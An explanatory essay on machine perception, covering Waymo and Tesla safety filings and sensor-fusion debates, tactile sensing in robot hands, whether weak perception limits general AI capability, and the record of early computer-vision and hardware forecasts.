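The recall filings sometimes show whether a failure was one of perception or judgement. The clearest case of bad judgement happened on 20 April 2026, on a flooded road with a 40 mph limit. A Waymo car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). A better camera or lidar would probably not have changed that. Waymo first responded by keeping its cars away from places and weather where flooding was likely.

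The school-bus failures of autumn 2025 were similar. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped or slowed for a bus with its red lights flashing, then set off again before the lights went out. They did so because new software for predicting what other road users would do had calculated that the cars were blocking the bus. The cars had detected the bus but misinterpreted the situation, which in the JDL model is a failure at level 2 or 3 rather than level 1. Waymo changed the software in November 2025, but NHTSA opened a new inquiry a year later because cars were still passing stopped buses.

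The Phoenix closures look like failures of perception, since the filing describes cars that "did not recognize" the signs, but this could mean either that the software missed a sign or that it detected the sign and didn't connect it with the lane ahead. According to NHTSA's filing, the seven cars in the Bay Area gave too much priority to other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. The June update was meant to correct both problems and to slow the car whenever it might be in a construction zone.

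One crash fits neither category well. In May 2026 a police officer directing traffic by hand signalled a Waymo to stop, and it did. Passing traffic then hid the officer, and the car moved off and hit a vehicle that came out from behind an obstruction. The car had read the signal correctly but failed to keep following it once the officer was out of sight, which is a problem of memory. Tracking software routinely keeps track of where a hidden cyclist should be, and the car needed to retain the officer's instruction in the same way.

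WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026) quotes Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, as saying that such a car can identify everything on the roadway but often "can't understand context". His description fits the floods and the buses well, but the Phoenix signs less well. Companies write these filings themselves and keep them short, so the division depends on how accurately they diagnose their own failures.

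### Cameras alone, or lidar and radar too?

Waymo does not blame a missing sensor or a disagreement between sensors in any of these filings, which is relevant to the industry's longest-running argument about perception. Waymo's fifth-generation cars carry 29 cameras, six radars and five lidars. Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021 and now relies on cameras alone.

The best argument for using only cameras is that people drive mainly by sight, so images must contain enough information to drive by if software can extract it. Cameras are also much cheaper, which matters to a company that wants the same hardware in millions of private cars. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has called lidar an unnecessary expense. According to IBTimes UK's *Waymo Driverless Taxis Now on Freeways* (2025), he argued in August 2025 that using several types of sensor makes a car less safe because their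 readings conflict, a problem he called "sensor contention". He said this was why Waymo's cars couldn't drive on highways.

The experiments on corrupted sensors partly support that argument, since bad data from one sensor can make the fused result worse. But weighting the sensors by reliability removed most of the loss, so contention is a reason to fuse carefully, not necessarily to remove a sensor. The claim's prediction about highways proved wrong within three months, when Waymo opened its freeway service. The ban a year later doesn't support the claim, because the known failures involved closed lanes, not conflicting sensors.

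The best argument for Waymo's approach is that different sensors fail in different conditions, so they are less likely to fail together. Lidar also measures distances that a camera system has to infer. In a 2022 comparison on nuScenes, cameras alone reached only half the detection score of fused sensors, but the comparison was unfair to cameras because it tested them on single frames. BEVDet4D, a camera system that also used earlier frames, scored 56.9 on the benchmark's broader measure, compared with 48.2 for its single-frame predecessor and 72.9 for the fused system BEVFusion. Using video therefore closed about a third of the gap, and camera software has had four more years to improve.

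The strongest evidence against relying on cameras alone comes from crashes in poor visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) examines nine crashes, one fatal, involving Full Self-Driving, Tesla's driver-assistance system that requires human supervision. When glare or something in the air, such as dust, impaired the cameras, the system either failed to detect the problem or warned the driver only just before the crash. Tesla's records revealed further crashes in which the system also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

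Tesla replies that a new method it calls direct photon counting eliminates the glare problem. NHTSA did not know when Tesla had installed it or in which cars. Tesla concluded that a separate update to the system that detects impaired cameras might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA widened the investigation to 3.2 million cars, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *NHTSA escalates investigation into Tesla's FSD system over visibility issues*. It was still asking Tesla for information in July 2026 (NHTSA, *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026).

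Nine crashes among millions of cars don't establish a crash rate, and people also crash in glare and dust. The nine crashes also don't show that lidar would have helped in every case, since fog degrades lidar too. Radar, which Tesla removed, works much better in fog.

Tesla's robotaxis are a more direct test, because they are meant to drive themselves. The service began in Austin in June 2025 with safety monitors aboard. In *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*, Jacobs counts nine crashes in about 500,000 miles that year, or one per 55,000 miles, and estimates that human drivers crash once per 200,000 miles, including unreported crashes.

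That comparison is too harsh. Companies have to report even very minor bumps, and IIHS judged only 22% of the self-driving crashes in its study serious enough for a person to report. If the same share applied to Tesla, it would have two such crashes, or one per 250,000 miles, which is about the human rate. But two crashes are too few to support a firm conclusion, and the monitors may have prevented others. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that remote human operators were driving in at least two of Tesla's crashes since July 2025, so those can't be blamed on the car's perception.

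The record for 2026 is better. Tesla reported no injuries in 3.11 million miles with no monitor aboard between January and mid-October, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed*. Human drivers would have about ten injury crashes over that distance, at the rate of 3.25 per million miles that Waymo uses for Austin. The difference is unlikely to be luck, but Tesla keeps these cars on slow streets, where human drivers also have fewer injuries. In September, Tesla put its first Cybercabs into commercial service in Austin. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) notes that they have no steering wheel or pedals.

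Three million miles is too short a distance to show whether Tesla is as safe as Waymo. If Tesla's true rate were one injury crash per million miles, about 50% higher than Waymo's 0.67, it would have about a 4% chance of having no injury crashes over that distance. At Waymo's rate, the chance would be about 12%. Roughly ten times the distance, on comparable roads, would be much more informative.

So a car doesn't need lidar to drive without a human on slow city streets in good conditions. The evidence that it doesn't need lidar at higher speeds or in bad visibility is much weaker, and I expect cameras plus at least radar to remain safer there than cameras alone. Even a large difference in crash rates between companies wouldn't show that the sensors caused it, because the companies also differ in software, maps and choice of roads. A fair test would be to train one company's system with and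 without the extra sensors and drive both versions on the same routes.

### Touch in robot hands

Robots that handle objects need a different combination of sensors. The hand often hides the object from the camera at the moment of contact, and an image doesn't show directly how hard the fingers are pressing. A two-fingered gripper holding an object of weight W has to press with each finger with a force of at least

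F = W / (2μ),

where μ is the friction between finger and object. A full paper cup of 300 grams weighs about 3 newtons. If μ is 0.5, each finger has to press with 3 newtons. If the cup is wet and μ is 0.2, it takes 7.5, which may be enough to crush it. The wet and dry cups can look the same to a camera. Force sensors measure how hard the fingers press, and touch sensors in the fingertips can detect the first slight slip, so the robot can tighten its grip before the cup falls.

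Vision is still better for finding the cup and planning how to reach it, so the useful sensor changes during the task. This makes training imbalance a particular risk. If a robot touches the cup for only one second of a ten-second recording, the touch readings are nearly constant for 90% of the training data, and a network can eliminate most of its error without them. To correct for this, engineers can give the moments of contact more weight in training, or blank out the camera at random, as they do for cars.

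A robot hand, unlike a car, can also check what it has perceived by squeezing an object lightly, measuring the response and trying again. If it drops a cup, the damage is usually minor.

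## Does weak perception hold back machine intelligence as a whole?

A robot that can't tell a wet cup from a dry one will drop things, however good its planner is. Whether weak perception also holds back machine intelligence more widely depends on what people mean when they call it the bottleneck. They make at least three claims:

1. Intelligence cannot develop without perception.
2. Today's AI systems would be far more capable in general if they saw better.
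3. Perception limits only work that involves a screen or the physical world.

The evidence is strongest for the claim that weak perception limits machines in screen-based and physical work, although there are other possible bottlenecks even there. It is weakest for the claim that intelligence cannot develop without perception, at least if perception means sight.

### LeCun's four-year-old

Yann LeCun, who pioneered convolutional networks and spent 12 years as Meta's chief AI scientist, prominently defends the claim that intelligence needs perception. In a 2024 interview quoted in *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun*, he said that intelligence cannot appear without "some grounding in some reality", though that reality could be simulated.

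His main argument compares amounts of data. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a set of lecture slides, assumed that a language model trains on 10¹³ tokens (words or pieces of words) of 2 bytes each. For a child, he multiplied the hours awake in the first four years by the capacity of the optic nerves:

text: 10¹³ × 2 = 2 × 10¹³ bytes
child: 16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million fibres × 10 bytes per second = 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes.

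The child has taken in 58 times as much, which LeCun rounds to 50. At that rate, a baby matches the language model's total after about 280 waking hours, or less than a month.

The 10 bytes per second is probably too high. In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) cite recordings from guinea-pig eyes which, scaled up to the human retina, suggest about 10⁷ bits per second per eye. Both eyes together would then send about 2.5 million bytes per second instead of LeCun's 20 million, which would reduce the child's lead from 58 times to 7.

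LeCun's own estimates have since moved in the same direction. According to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, he said in 2026 that all the text on the internet and a four-year-old's visual experience each come to roughly 10¹⁴ bytes. The child no longer comes out ahead, partly because LeCun raised his estimate for text and partly because he lowered his estimate for vision.

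The answer also depends on where between the eye and the brain one measures the data rate. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* describes an estimate that each of the 6 million light-sensitive cone cells in one eye produces about 270 bits per second. *The restless brain* gives much lower rates for the data leaving the retina and the data reaching the input layer of the visual cortex. The table applies each rate to LeCun's 16,000 hours.

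| Point of measurement | Bits per second | Bytes by age four | Compared with LeCun's 2024 figure for text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cone cells of one eye | 1.6 × 10⁹ | 1.2 × 10¹⁶ | 580 times as much |
| Optic nerves, LeCun's 2024 figure | 1.6 × 10⁸ | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 58 times as much |
| Optic nerves, scaled up from guinea pigs | 2 × 10⁷ | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 7 times as much |
| Output of the retina, lower estimate | 10⁶ | 7 × 10¹² | about a third |
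| Input layer of the visual cortex | 10⁴ | 7 × 10¹⁰ | 0.4% |

The comparison is weak evidence because its result can range from 580 times to 0.4%. Bytes of visual data and bytes of text also differ in kind. Most of what reaches the eye nearly repeats what reached it a moment before, whereas a person writing a sentence has already thought about what they saw and left out almost all of it.

LeCun accepts that the visual stream is redundant but says it is dense with information about how the world works. This is a reasonable reply, because a child who watches a hundred objects fall can learn to predict how the next one will fall. But his argument then depends on what a child can learn from sight, not on the number of bytes.

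Comparing the number of words that children and language models learn from seems to support LeCun's argument. Frank (2023) estimates that a child hears at most about a million words a month, or 60 million by the age of five. One language model was reportedly trained on 3.6 × 10¹² tokens, 60,000 times as many. Something other than words must be helping the child, and sight is an obvious candidate.

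### People blind from birth

Evidence from blind children suggests that sight does not make the difference. According to *A Hierarchical Energy-Based Model for Multimodal Cognition* (2026), they learn grammar on the same timeline as sighted children and use words such as "look" and "see" appropriately from an early age. Recent research also suggests that the language they hear is not systematically different from what sighted children hear, so extra words don't seem to make up for the lack of sight.

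Other abilities also develop without sight. In *Does Blindness Boost Working Memory?*, Rindermann, Ackermann and te Nijenhuis (2020) tested 249 children in South Africa and Austria and found that the blind children scored 14 IQ points higher than the sighted children on working memory, which is only one part of an intelligence test. *Adults’ spatial scaling of tactile maps* notes that people blind from an early age typically match sighted people on spatial tasks, often by using words or remembered movements instead of mental pictures. Xie and Alanwar report that people born blind largely agree with sighted people about the shape, texture and size of animals, and differ most on colour.

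Xie and Alanwar cite a rough estimate from the 1980s that vision delivers 10⁷ bits per second, touch 10⁶, and hearing and smell 10⁵ each. By that estimate, a person without sight misses about 90% of the sensory data and still becomes fully intelligent, which is a serious problem for an argument based on the volume of data.

Evidence from blind people is much less of a problem for LeCun's broader claim about grounding. *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (2025) points out that blind people still have touch and hearing, which language models lack. No human example can show what a mind would be like with no senses at all.

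### Mathematics without good eyesight

Philosophers disagree about what language models can learn from text. Harnad compared a system that has only symbols to someone learning Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, who can look up every word but never find out what any of them refers to. Piantadosi and Hill reply that meaning comes from how a system's internal states relate to one another, and that a model can learn those relations from text. Xie and Alanwar take a position in between, that text contains the relations between concepts but not their sensory content. On their view, a model can learn that scarlet is closer to crimson than to blue without knowing what any of these colors looks like.

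AI systems did not need good visual perception to do research-level mathematics. LeCun's 2024 slides listed reasoning, planning and mathematics among the things that standard language models were not good for. By the autumn of 2026, AI systems had solved famous open problems in mathematics, while the best models still couldn't reliably count the rings in a picture.

People with senses wrote the text that the models trained on, though, and many models also train on images. The results therefore show that a machine can learn a great deal from people's perception, but not that intelligence could arise in a world where nothing perceived anything.

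So far, there is also little evidence that adding images gives models the sensory understanding they lack. *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* tested models on sensory contrasts, and both text-only models and models trained on images scored between 50% and 70%. But the models date from 2025 or earlier, and still photographs are a poor substitute for bodily experience, so LeCun could fairly say that nobody has yet tried what he recommends.

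LeCun recommends changing how machines learn from what they see, rather than improving their vision. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says he worked on video because "if we can do video, we can do everything". When a camera pans across a room, no system can predict the pattern of a carpet that hasn't yet come into view, so training a system to predict every pixel works badly. His method, JEPA, trains a network to summarise a scene and predict the next summary, leaving out unpredictable details. The aim is a world model, which predicts how an action would change the state of the world and so lets a machine plan. His new company, AMI, has raised a reported $1 billion to build such models, so he has a financial interest in the argument.

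### Spatial intelligence

Fei-Fei Li, who created ImageNet, makes a related case in *From Words to Worlds* (2025), where she calls spatial intelligence the scaffolding on which human cognition is built. She uses the term for the ability to understand how things are arranged, how they move and what would happen if one acted on them. People use it to park a car, catch keys or pour coffee while half asleep. She calls language models "wordsmiths in the dark" and says that even those trained on images rarely beat chance at estimating distance, orientation and size.

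Her historical examples are meant to show that abstract thought also depends on this ability. Watson and Crick found the structure of DNA by moving metal plates and wire until the parts fitted. Eratosthenes calculated the size of the Earth from the angle of a shadow in Alexandria, which was about 7 degrees when the sun was directly over another city.

The shadow example supports her argument less than it seems to. Since 7 degrees is about a fiftieth of a circle, the Earth's circumference is about fifty times the distance between the two cities. A language model can easily do this calculation if given the angle and the distance. It would need sight to measure the shadow, and perhaps something like spatial imagination to understand why the shadow matters. Measuring, reasoning and imagining are different abilities, and a model could be weak at one but not the others. The blind people who match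 sighted people on spatial tasks show that humans, too, can have spatial intelligence without eyesight.

Fei-Fei Li wants to build world models that can generate consistent 3D scenes, accept many kinds of input, and predict what an action will do. Like LeCun, she proposes much more than a better visual encoder. Her argument is stronger when it concerns physical work. Few people would dispute her statement in TMTPost's *Fei-Fei Li Lays Out Vision for Spatial Intelligence and Hybrid World Models* that "you can't put out a fire with language alone."

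### One ability in ten

One way to estimate how much weak vision limits the general capability of today's systems is to list the abilities that make up general intelligence and see how much of the shortfall is visual. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes its list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of tests on people, and scores each of the ten, including visual processing, out of 10 points.

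GPT-5 scored 57 out of 100, and poor vision lowered the total less than poor memory did. Of the 43 missing points, the three kinds of memory on the list accounted for 22, speed for 7 and vision for 6. GPT-5 scored 4 for visual processing and 0 for storing new long-term memories, so perfect vision would have raised its total to 63 and perfect memory storage to 67.

That undercounts vision somewhat, because visual items also appear under other headings. Working memory includes remembering images and answering questions about long videos, and speed includes searching a picture for a target. The scores are also for GPT-5 in October 2025, and newer models do much better on several visual tests.

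The weighting is a bigger issue. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth, and they say the score does not directly predict automation. They also left out touch and motor skills on purpose. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reports that they dropped six physical or sensory abilities found in a standard version of the underlying theory of human intelligence. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same theory but makes visual processing one of only four cognitive abilities and scores sensory and motor skills separately. Whoever designs the score therefore partly decides how much of intelligence counts as visual.

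Adding up points also assumes that strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another, which isn't true when the weak ability is a bottleneck. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) tries averages that low scores pull down more sharply, such as the geometric mean, which multiplies n scores together and takes the nth root. Scores of 100 and 0 have a plain average of 50 but a geometric mean of 0.

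The choice of average greatly changes GPT-5's overall score for vision. In percentages, GPT-5 scored 50 on visual perception, 67 on generating images, and 0 on both visual reasoning and scanning a complex scene. The weighted average is 40, while the weighted geometric mean, which is designed to expose bottlenecks, is about 1. But if the geometric mean is applied to all ten abilities, the zero for memory storage drags the total down to almost nothing whatever the score for vision, so by this measure memory would be GPT-5's bottleneck before vision.

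None of this measures how a model would perform if only its sight improved. *VisRes Bench* comes closest, finding that GPT-5 solved far more puzzles from written descriptions than from photographs. Better sight would clearly help a lot when the facts are in a picture, but it would do little for a contract or a proof that the model already receives entirely as text.

### Software and screens

Comparing different kinds of work gives a better idea of where perception matters. METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compared nine benchmarks using scores up to about March 2025. Horizons for software, mathematics contests and science questions ranged from 50 to 200 minutes or more. Horizons for operating a computer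 through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, at about two minutes.

Both were growing at similar rates, so the gap is effectively a delay. At one doubling every four months, a 50-fold increase takes about 23 months, and METR estimated that computer use was about two years behind.

METR's data give some reason to doubt that poor vision explains the short time horizons on computer-use tasks. Horizons were about equally short on the two computer-use benchmarks, although OSWorld gives the model a picture of the screen and WebArena gives it the structure of the web page as text, so the model hardly needs to see anything. The OSWorld paper attributes 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. A missed click could mean that the model misjudged where the button was, which is a perceptual error, or that it found the button and gave the wrong coordinates.

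Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* shows an odd gap between people and AI systems on OSWorld. People completed about 73% of its tasks, in a median time of under two minutes, when the best systems completed a little over 40%. These figures predate the current models and don't measure their performance.

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR reported in November 2026 that public models' software horizons had since grown to as much as 27 hours on new, harder tasks, doubling about every 3.6 months. If computer use were still two years behind, its horizon would now be less than an hour, roughly where software's was in late 2024. That is an extrapolation, and the lag may well have changed. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR still expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically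 valuable tasks.

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, is closer to ordinary paid work. AI agents attempt real freelance projects, and the score is the percentage of projects on which their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent initially scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

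A sixteenfold rise in 13 months, while the best models still got nearly half of *Humanity's Sixth Sense* wrong, is hard to reconcile with the idea that weak perception severely limits useful work. But the agents still failed on most projects, and an overall score doesn't show how many of those failures came from visual errors, misunderstanding the client or careless work.

### Robots that ignore what they are told

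Physical work needs perception almost by definition, and machines have progressed more slowly at physical tasks. METR found that its performance measure took about 20 months to double for Tesla's driver-assistance software, compared with two to six months for software and reasoning tasks. LeCun points out that no machine can clear a dinner table and load the dishwasher as a ten-year-old can.

Even so, a robot can fail at a physical task for reasons other than sight. Xie and Alanwar trained robot systems that take both camera images and written instructions. When only the instruction identified the task, one system did the right thing in 97% of trials. In scenes where the layout had always identified the task during training, it never carried out a changed instruction. A second system, π0.5, obeyed the changed instruction 28% of the time. The first system could follow instructions, but its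 training had not required it to use them when the scene was enough.

They also tested how six vision-language models combine a picture with a text that contradicts it. The models gave more weight to the more reliable source, as inverse-variance weighting requires, but adjusted the weights by only 11% to 82% of the required amount. This is a failure of fusion, which a sharper image would not necessarily correct. Better decision-making would likewise have helped Waymo's cars more than better sensors, since the cars detected a flooded road and a stopped school bus and then drove on.

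### Memory, planning and reliability

Researchers, often the same ones who point to perception, also name several other bottlenecks. In his 2024 interview, LeCun listed four abilities that language models lacked: understanding the physical world, persistent memory, reasoning and planning. Only the first is closely tied to perception. Fei-Fei Li says that continuous learning is essential for robots.

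Memory and continual learning are probably the strongest rivals to perception as a bottleneck. A model's parameters normally stop changing when training ends, so it loses what it works out in one session unless software saves notes and shows them to it later. METR says its time horizons are closer to what a new hire or an outside contractor could do than to the work of a professional who knows the job. A new hire usually sees well but lacks months of experience with the firm, and a model that can't accumulate such experience keeps that disadvantage.

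Planning looks like less of a general bottleneck than it did in 2024. LeCun's example is a trip from New York to Paris, which has to be broken down into steps such as reaching the airport, hailing a taxi and leaving the building, down to moving individual muscles. He said nobody knew how to train a system to learn those levels. Models that complete software tasks of a day or more must be breaking down those tasks in a somewhat similar way, though this doesn't extend to physical movement.

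Reliability is harder to separate from perception. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that horizons were about five times shorter when a model had to succeed 80% of the time instead of 50%, and that models did much worse on messier, less structured tasks. LeCun's slides give a simple formula for why long tasks fail. If each step goes wrong with probability e, and errors are independent and never corrected, the chance of getting through n steps is

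P = (1 − e)ⁿ.

Suppose a computer task takes 50 clicks and a model places each one correctly 98% of the time. If errors are independent and a single wrong click fails the task, the model finishes 36% of the time. Better perception that raised the accuracy of each click to 99.8% would increase that to 90%. The model could get the same improvement by noticing and undoing wrong clicks, without aiming better. LeCun used the same calculation to argue that language models were doomed, but he conceded that independence is a very strong assumption. Models can now complete longer tasks, which suggests that they catch many of their own mistakes.

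### How to tell the bottlenecks apart

Researchers could test perception alone by giving a model the same computer tasks twice, once with screenshots and once with an exact written list of everything on the screen and its position. If the score rose sharply with the list, that would show perception was the limit. Comparing OSWorld with WebArena is a cruder test because the two use different tasks. Researchers could also have a person do the clicking while the model decides what to click, which would separate the model's ability to find a button from its ability to click it accurately.

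To test memory, researchers could instead set 20 jobs for the same imaginary company, with customs that the model has to learn along the way. A person should be much better at the twentieth job than at the first. If a model given perfect written descriptions showed no such improvement, better perception would not fix the problem.

Task length can also help distinguish errors of perception from failures of planning. Errors of perception should affect short tasks as well as long ones and increase with the number of things the model has to look at. Failures of planning should increase with task length even when the number of visual steps stays the same. Researchers could also repeat each task to test reliability. A model that misreads the same button every time has a specific gap in perception, while one that succeeds on seven tries out of ten can evidently recognize the button and needs a way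 to catch its mistakes.

To test LeCun's claim that intelligence needs grounding, researchers would need to vary what models are trained on. They could train two models with equal computing power, one on text alone and one on text and a great deal of video, then compare them on tasks that involve no images, such as planning an experiment or analysing a legal dispute. If the model trained on video did clearly better, that would be the best evidence yet that perception improves intelligence in general. If it did better only on physical and visual questions, perception would seem to be one ability among several, and a bottleneck only for tasks that use it.

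## What dates did researchers give before 2016, and what happened?

Researchers at first expected machine vision far too soon, and some later underestimated how fast it was progressing. In 1966 a group at MIT planned to have a computer naming cups and tools by the end of the summer, but this took decades. In 2014, two years after neural networks transformed the ImageNet contest, one specialist's estimate for early vision implied nearly four more centuries of work. The best forecast of the period, about the price of computing, came true roughly on time, but human-level sight did not follow.

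### The Summer Vision Project

*The Summer Vision Project* (Papert, 1966) divided a vision system into parts that eleven people at MIT could build separately over the summer. Seymour Papert, a mathematician, led MIT's AI group with Marvin Minsky. The finished program was meant to take a picture from an electronic camera, separate likely objects from the background, and name them by matching them with a list of known objects.

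The goal for July was to analyse scenes of non-overlapping balls, bricks and cylinders with plain faces against a plain background. In August the group would move on to objects with complicated surfaces, such as a cigarette packet with writing on it, and then to tools and cups.

The project is now a well-known story of overconfidence. Jayatilaka (2023), in *The summer vision project*, describes it as a plan to solve most open problems in computer vision in one summer. Turk (2016), in *50 years of computer vision*, calls the story only partly true. Turk heard Minsky tell a class that the group had not been so naive, and that an undergraduate, Gerald Sussman, ran the project to bring in a fresh perspective. The memo supports Minsky about the scope, since Papert wanted only "a significant part of a visual system". But the group's later reports show that the timetable was still far too optimistic.

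Ten months after the memo, Maguire and Arnold (1967), in *Intelligent robots*, reported that Minsky's machine could only stack identical blocks. Curved blocks were planned next. By spring 1968 the system could recognise blocks of various sizes and shapes, according to Technology Review's *Real-World Machines* (1968). In 1970 it copied a structure whose blocks partly hid one another, which was harder than anything in the July plan. Minsky and Papert (1971), in *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1971–1972*, recall that their first success was a single well-lit cube with no shadows.

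Work on cups took much longer. Seven years after the memo, Minsky and Papert (1973) wrote in *Proposal to ARPA for Continued Research on A.I. for 1973* that the system could still handle only flat-sided objects with plain surfaces. One researcher was studying how to describe bottles and cups.

| Papert's goal | Planned for | When machines met it |
|---|---|---|
| Separate bricks with plain faces | July 1966 | By May 1967 for identical blocks, 1968 for various sizes |
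| Balls and cylinders | July 1966 | Not yet in MIT's main system in June 1973 |
| Objects with writing or coloured bands | August 1966 | 1990s |
| Tools and cups | August 1966 | About 2012, in ordinary photographs |

The last two dates are rough. The 1990s date comes from *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (Moravec, 2000), which lists locating textured objects among the things vision systems had recently begun to do. The 2012 date is the year of the breakthrough on ImageNet, a much harder test than Papert had in mind. A program that only had to tell three cups apart on an empty table would have succeeded earlier.

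The group had identified part of the problem by 1970. Minsky and Papert (1969) explain in *1968–1969 Progress Report* that most vision programs worked through a fixed series of stages that cleaned up the picture, sharpened its features, found edges and corners, grouped them into objects, and named the objects. Each stage passed its mistakes on to the next, so errors accumulated.

The early stages also lacked information that only the later ones could supply. A faint line might be the edge of a block, a shadow or a scratch, and a program often can't distinguish these until it has identified the object. Minsky and Papert proposed letting the later stages make the earlier ones re-examine the image. This helped with blocks, but the success with blocks was a good example of what Malik later called the fallacy of the successful first step.

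### MIT's three-year forecast of 1973

Minsky and Papert made another forecast in their 1973 proposal. They listed several milestones and wrote that they "would be surprised if any of them took as much as three years". The milestones included:

- following an instruction in ordinary English to find and replace a faulty diode on a circuit board that the machine had never seen;
- making a cup of instant coffee;
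- describing in words what a drawing or cartoon shows.

The three years ended in June 1976. *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec, 1976), dated July 1976 and revised in 1978, reports that some programs could by then do very simple inspections, such as deciding whether there was a screw at the end of a shaft. Moravec considered seeing, hearing and common sense the most disappointing areas of AI.

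It took about half a century for machines to be able to describe a cartoon, and vision-language models still misread some details. The coffee test was hard because the cups, pot and spoon could be anywhere on the table, and the robot had to track the coffee's level as it poured and detect whether a cup had fallen over. That kind of handling is still difficult for robots outside prepared settings.

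The proposal's forecast was better for combining different kinds of information, the closest it came to sensor fusion. Minsky and Papert called the use of colour and distance alongside brightness an "imminent advance". Their system already located objects by combining two methods, one based on the camera's focus and the other on guesses about which object was resting on which. The focus method was less accurate but never produced the gross errors that the other did. In the 1980s Moravec's laboratory merged many noisy sensor readings into maps by adding up the evidence that each small square of floor was empty or occupied.

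Not everyone in early AI was this optimistic. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, found that the hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that later writers often exaggerate it. *Life* magazine quoted Minsky in 1970 as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but he vehemently denied saying it. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, 27% expected adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, but the largest group, 42%, thought it would take more than 50 years.

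Herbert Simon's 1960 forecast is also better than its reputation. He was badly wrong that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years, but he added that people would keep their greatest advantage in jobs that require flexible handling of rough surroundings, and in some kinds of personal service. More than sixty years later, that still looks right. John McCarthy, who founded Stanford's AI laboratory, was more cautious, and was reported in 1978 as saying that domestic robots were between five and 500 years away.

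### Moravec's retina calculation

Hans Moravec tried to replace such guesses with a calculation. He reasoned that if researchers knew how much computing the brain does, they could use trends in the price of computing to predict when machines would match it. He started with the retina because scientists understood it well and robot programs already did similar work.

Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, sets out the steps. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, and each reports an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, and the retina handles about ten images a second. The brain is about 100,000 times the size of the retina. So:

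one image: 1 million detections × 100 instructions = 100 million instructions
retina: 100 million × 10 images per second = 1 billion instructions per second
brain: 1 billion × 100,000 = 100 trillion instructions per second.

The estimate for the retina is reasonable, since it compares two systems that do nearly the same job. The last step is much weaker because it assumes that the rest of the brain does as much computing per cubic centimetre as the retina. Moravec called it a "risky extrapolation". In the 1980s he had scaled up by the number of neurons instead and got 10 trillion.

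He also used chess to check his estimate of the brain's power. By that estimate, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 had about a thirtieth of the brain's power, and he thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brain to chess. But nobody had measured the fraction Kasparov used, and a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded just as plausible.

Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, describes how his dates changed.

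| Time of forecast | Instructions per second | What would provide them | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 trillion | A project on the scale of Apollo, costing a few billion dollars | About 1984 |
| Late 1970s | 1 trillion | A supercomputer, given the effort that weapons laboratories received | About 2000 |
| Mid-1980s | 10 trillion | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| Late 1990s | 100 trillion | A $1,000 personal computer | About 2030 |

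The first two dates depended on spending that never came, so their accuracy is hard to judge. Moravec's date hardly changed after the mid-1980s, even though he now required ten times the computing power at a tenth of the price, because computing had become cheaper faster than he had expected.

### The $1,000 brain arrived early

We can test the last forecast against the price of graphics processors, the chips that now run most neural networks. Ponce's *A Dollar Buys Far More AI Computation Than a Decade Ago* charts the best value available each year. In 2024 dollars, one dollar bought about 500 million calculations per second in 2008 and over 50 billion in 2022. In 1998, $1,000 was worth about $1,900 in 2024 dollars, which would have bought roughly 100 trillion calculations per second at the 2022 price. By this measure, the hardware arrived in 2022, about eight years early. That date also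 fits the forecast of the 2020s in Moravec's *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998).

The match is not exact. According to Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), such figures cover only the purchase price, not electricity or cooling. A graphics card also needs a computer around it, and if the rest of the machine doubled the cost, the date would move to about 2024. The figures do use the same number format throughout, which matters because, according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026), comparing old chips with new ones running in less precise formats nearly doubles the apparent progress.

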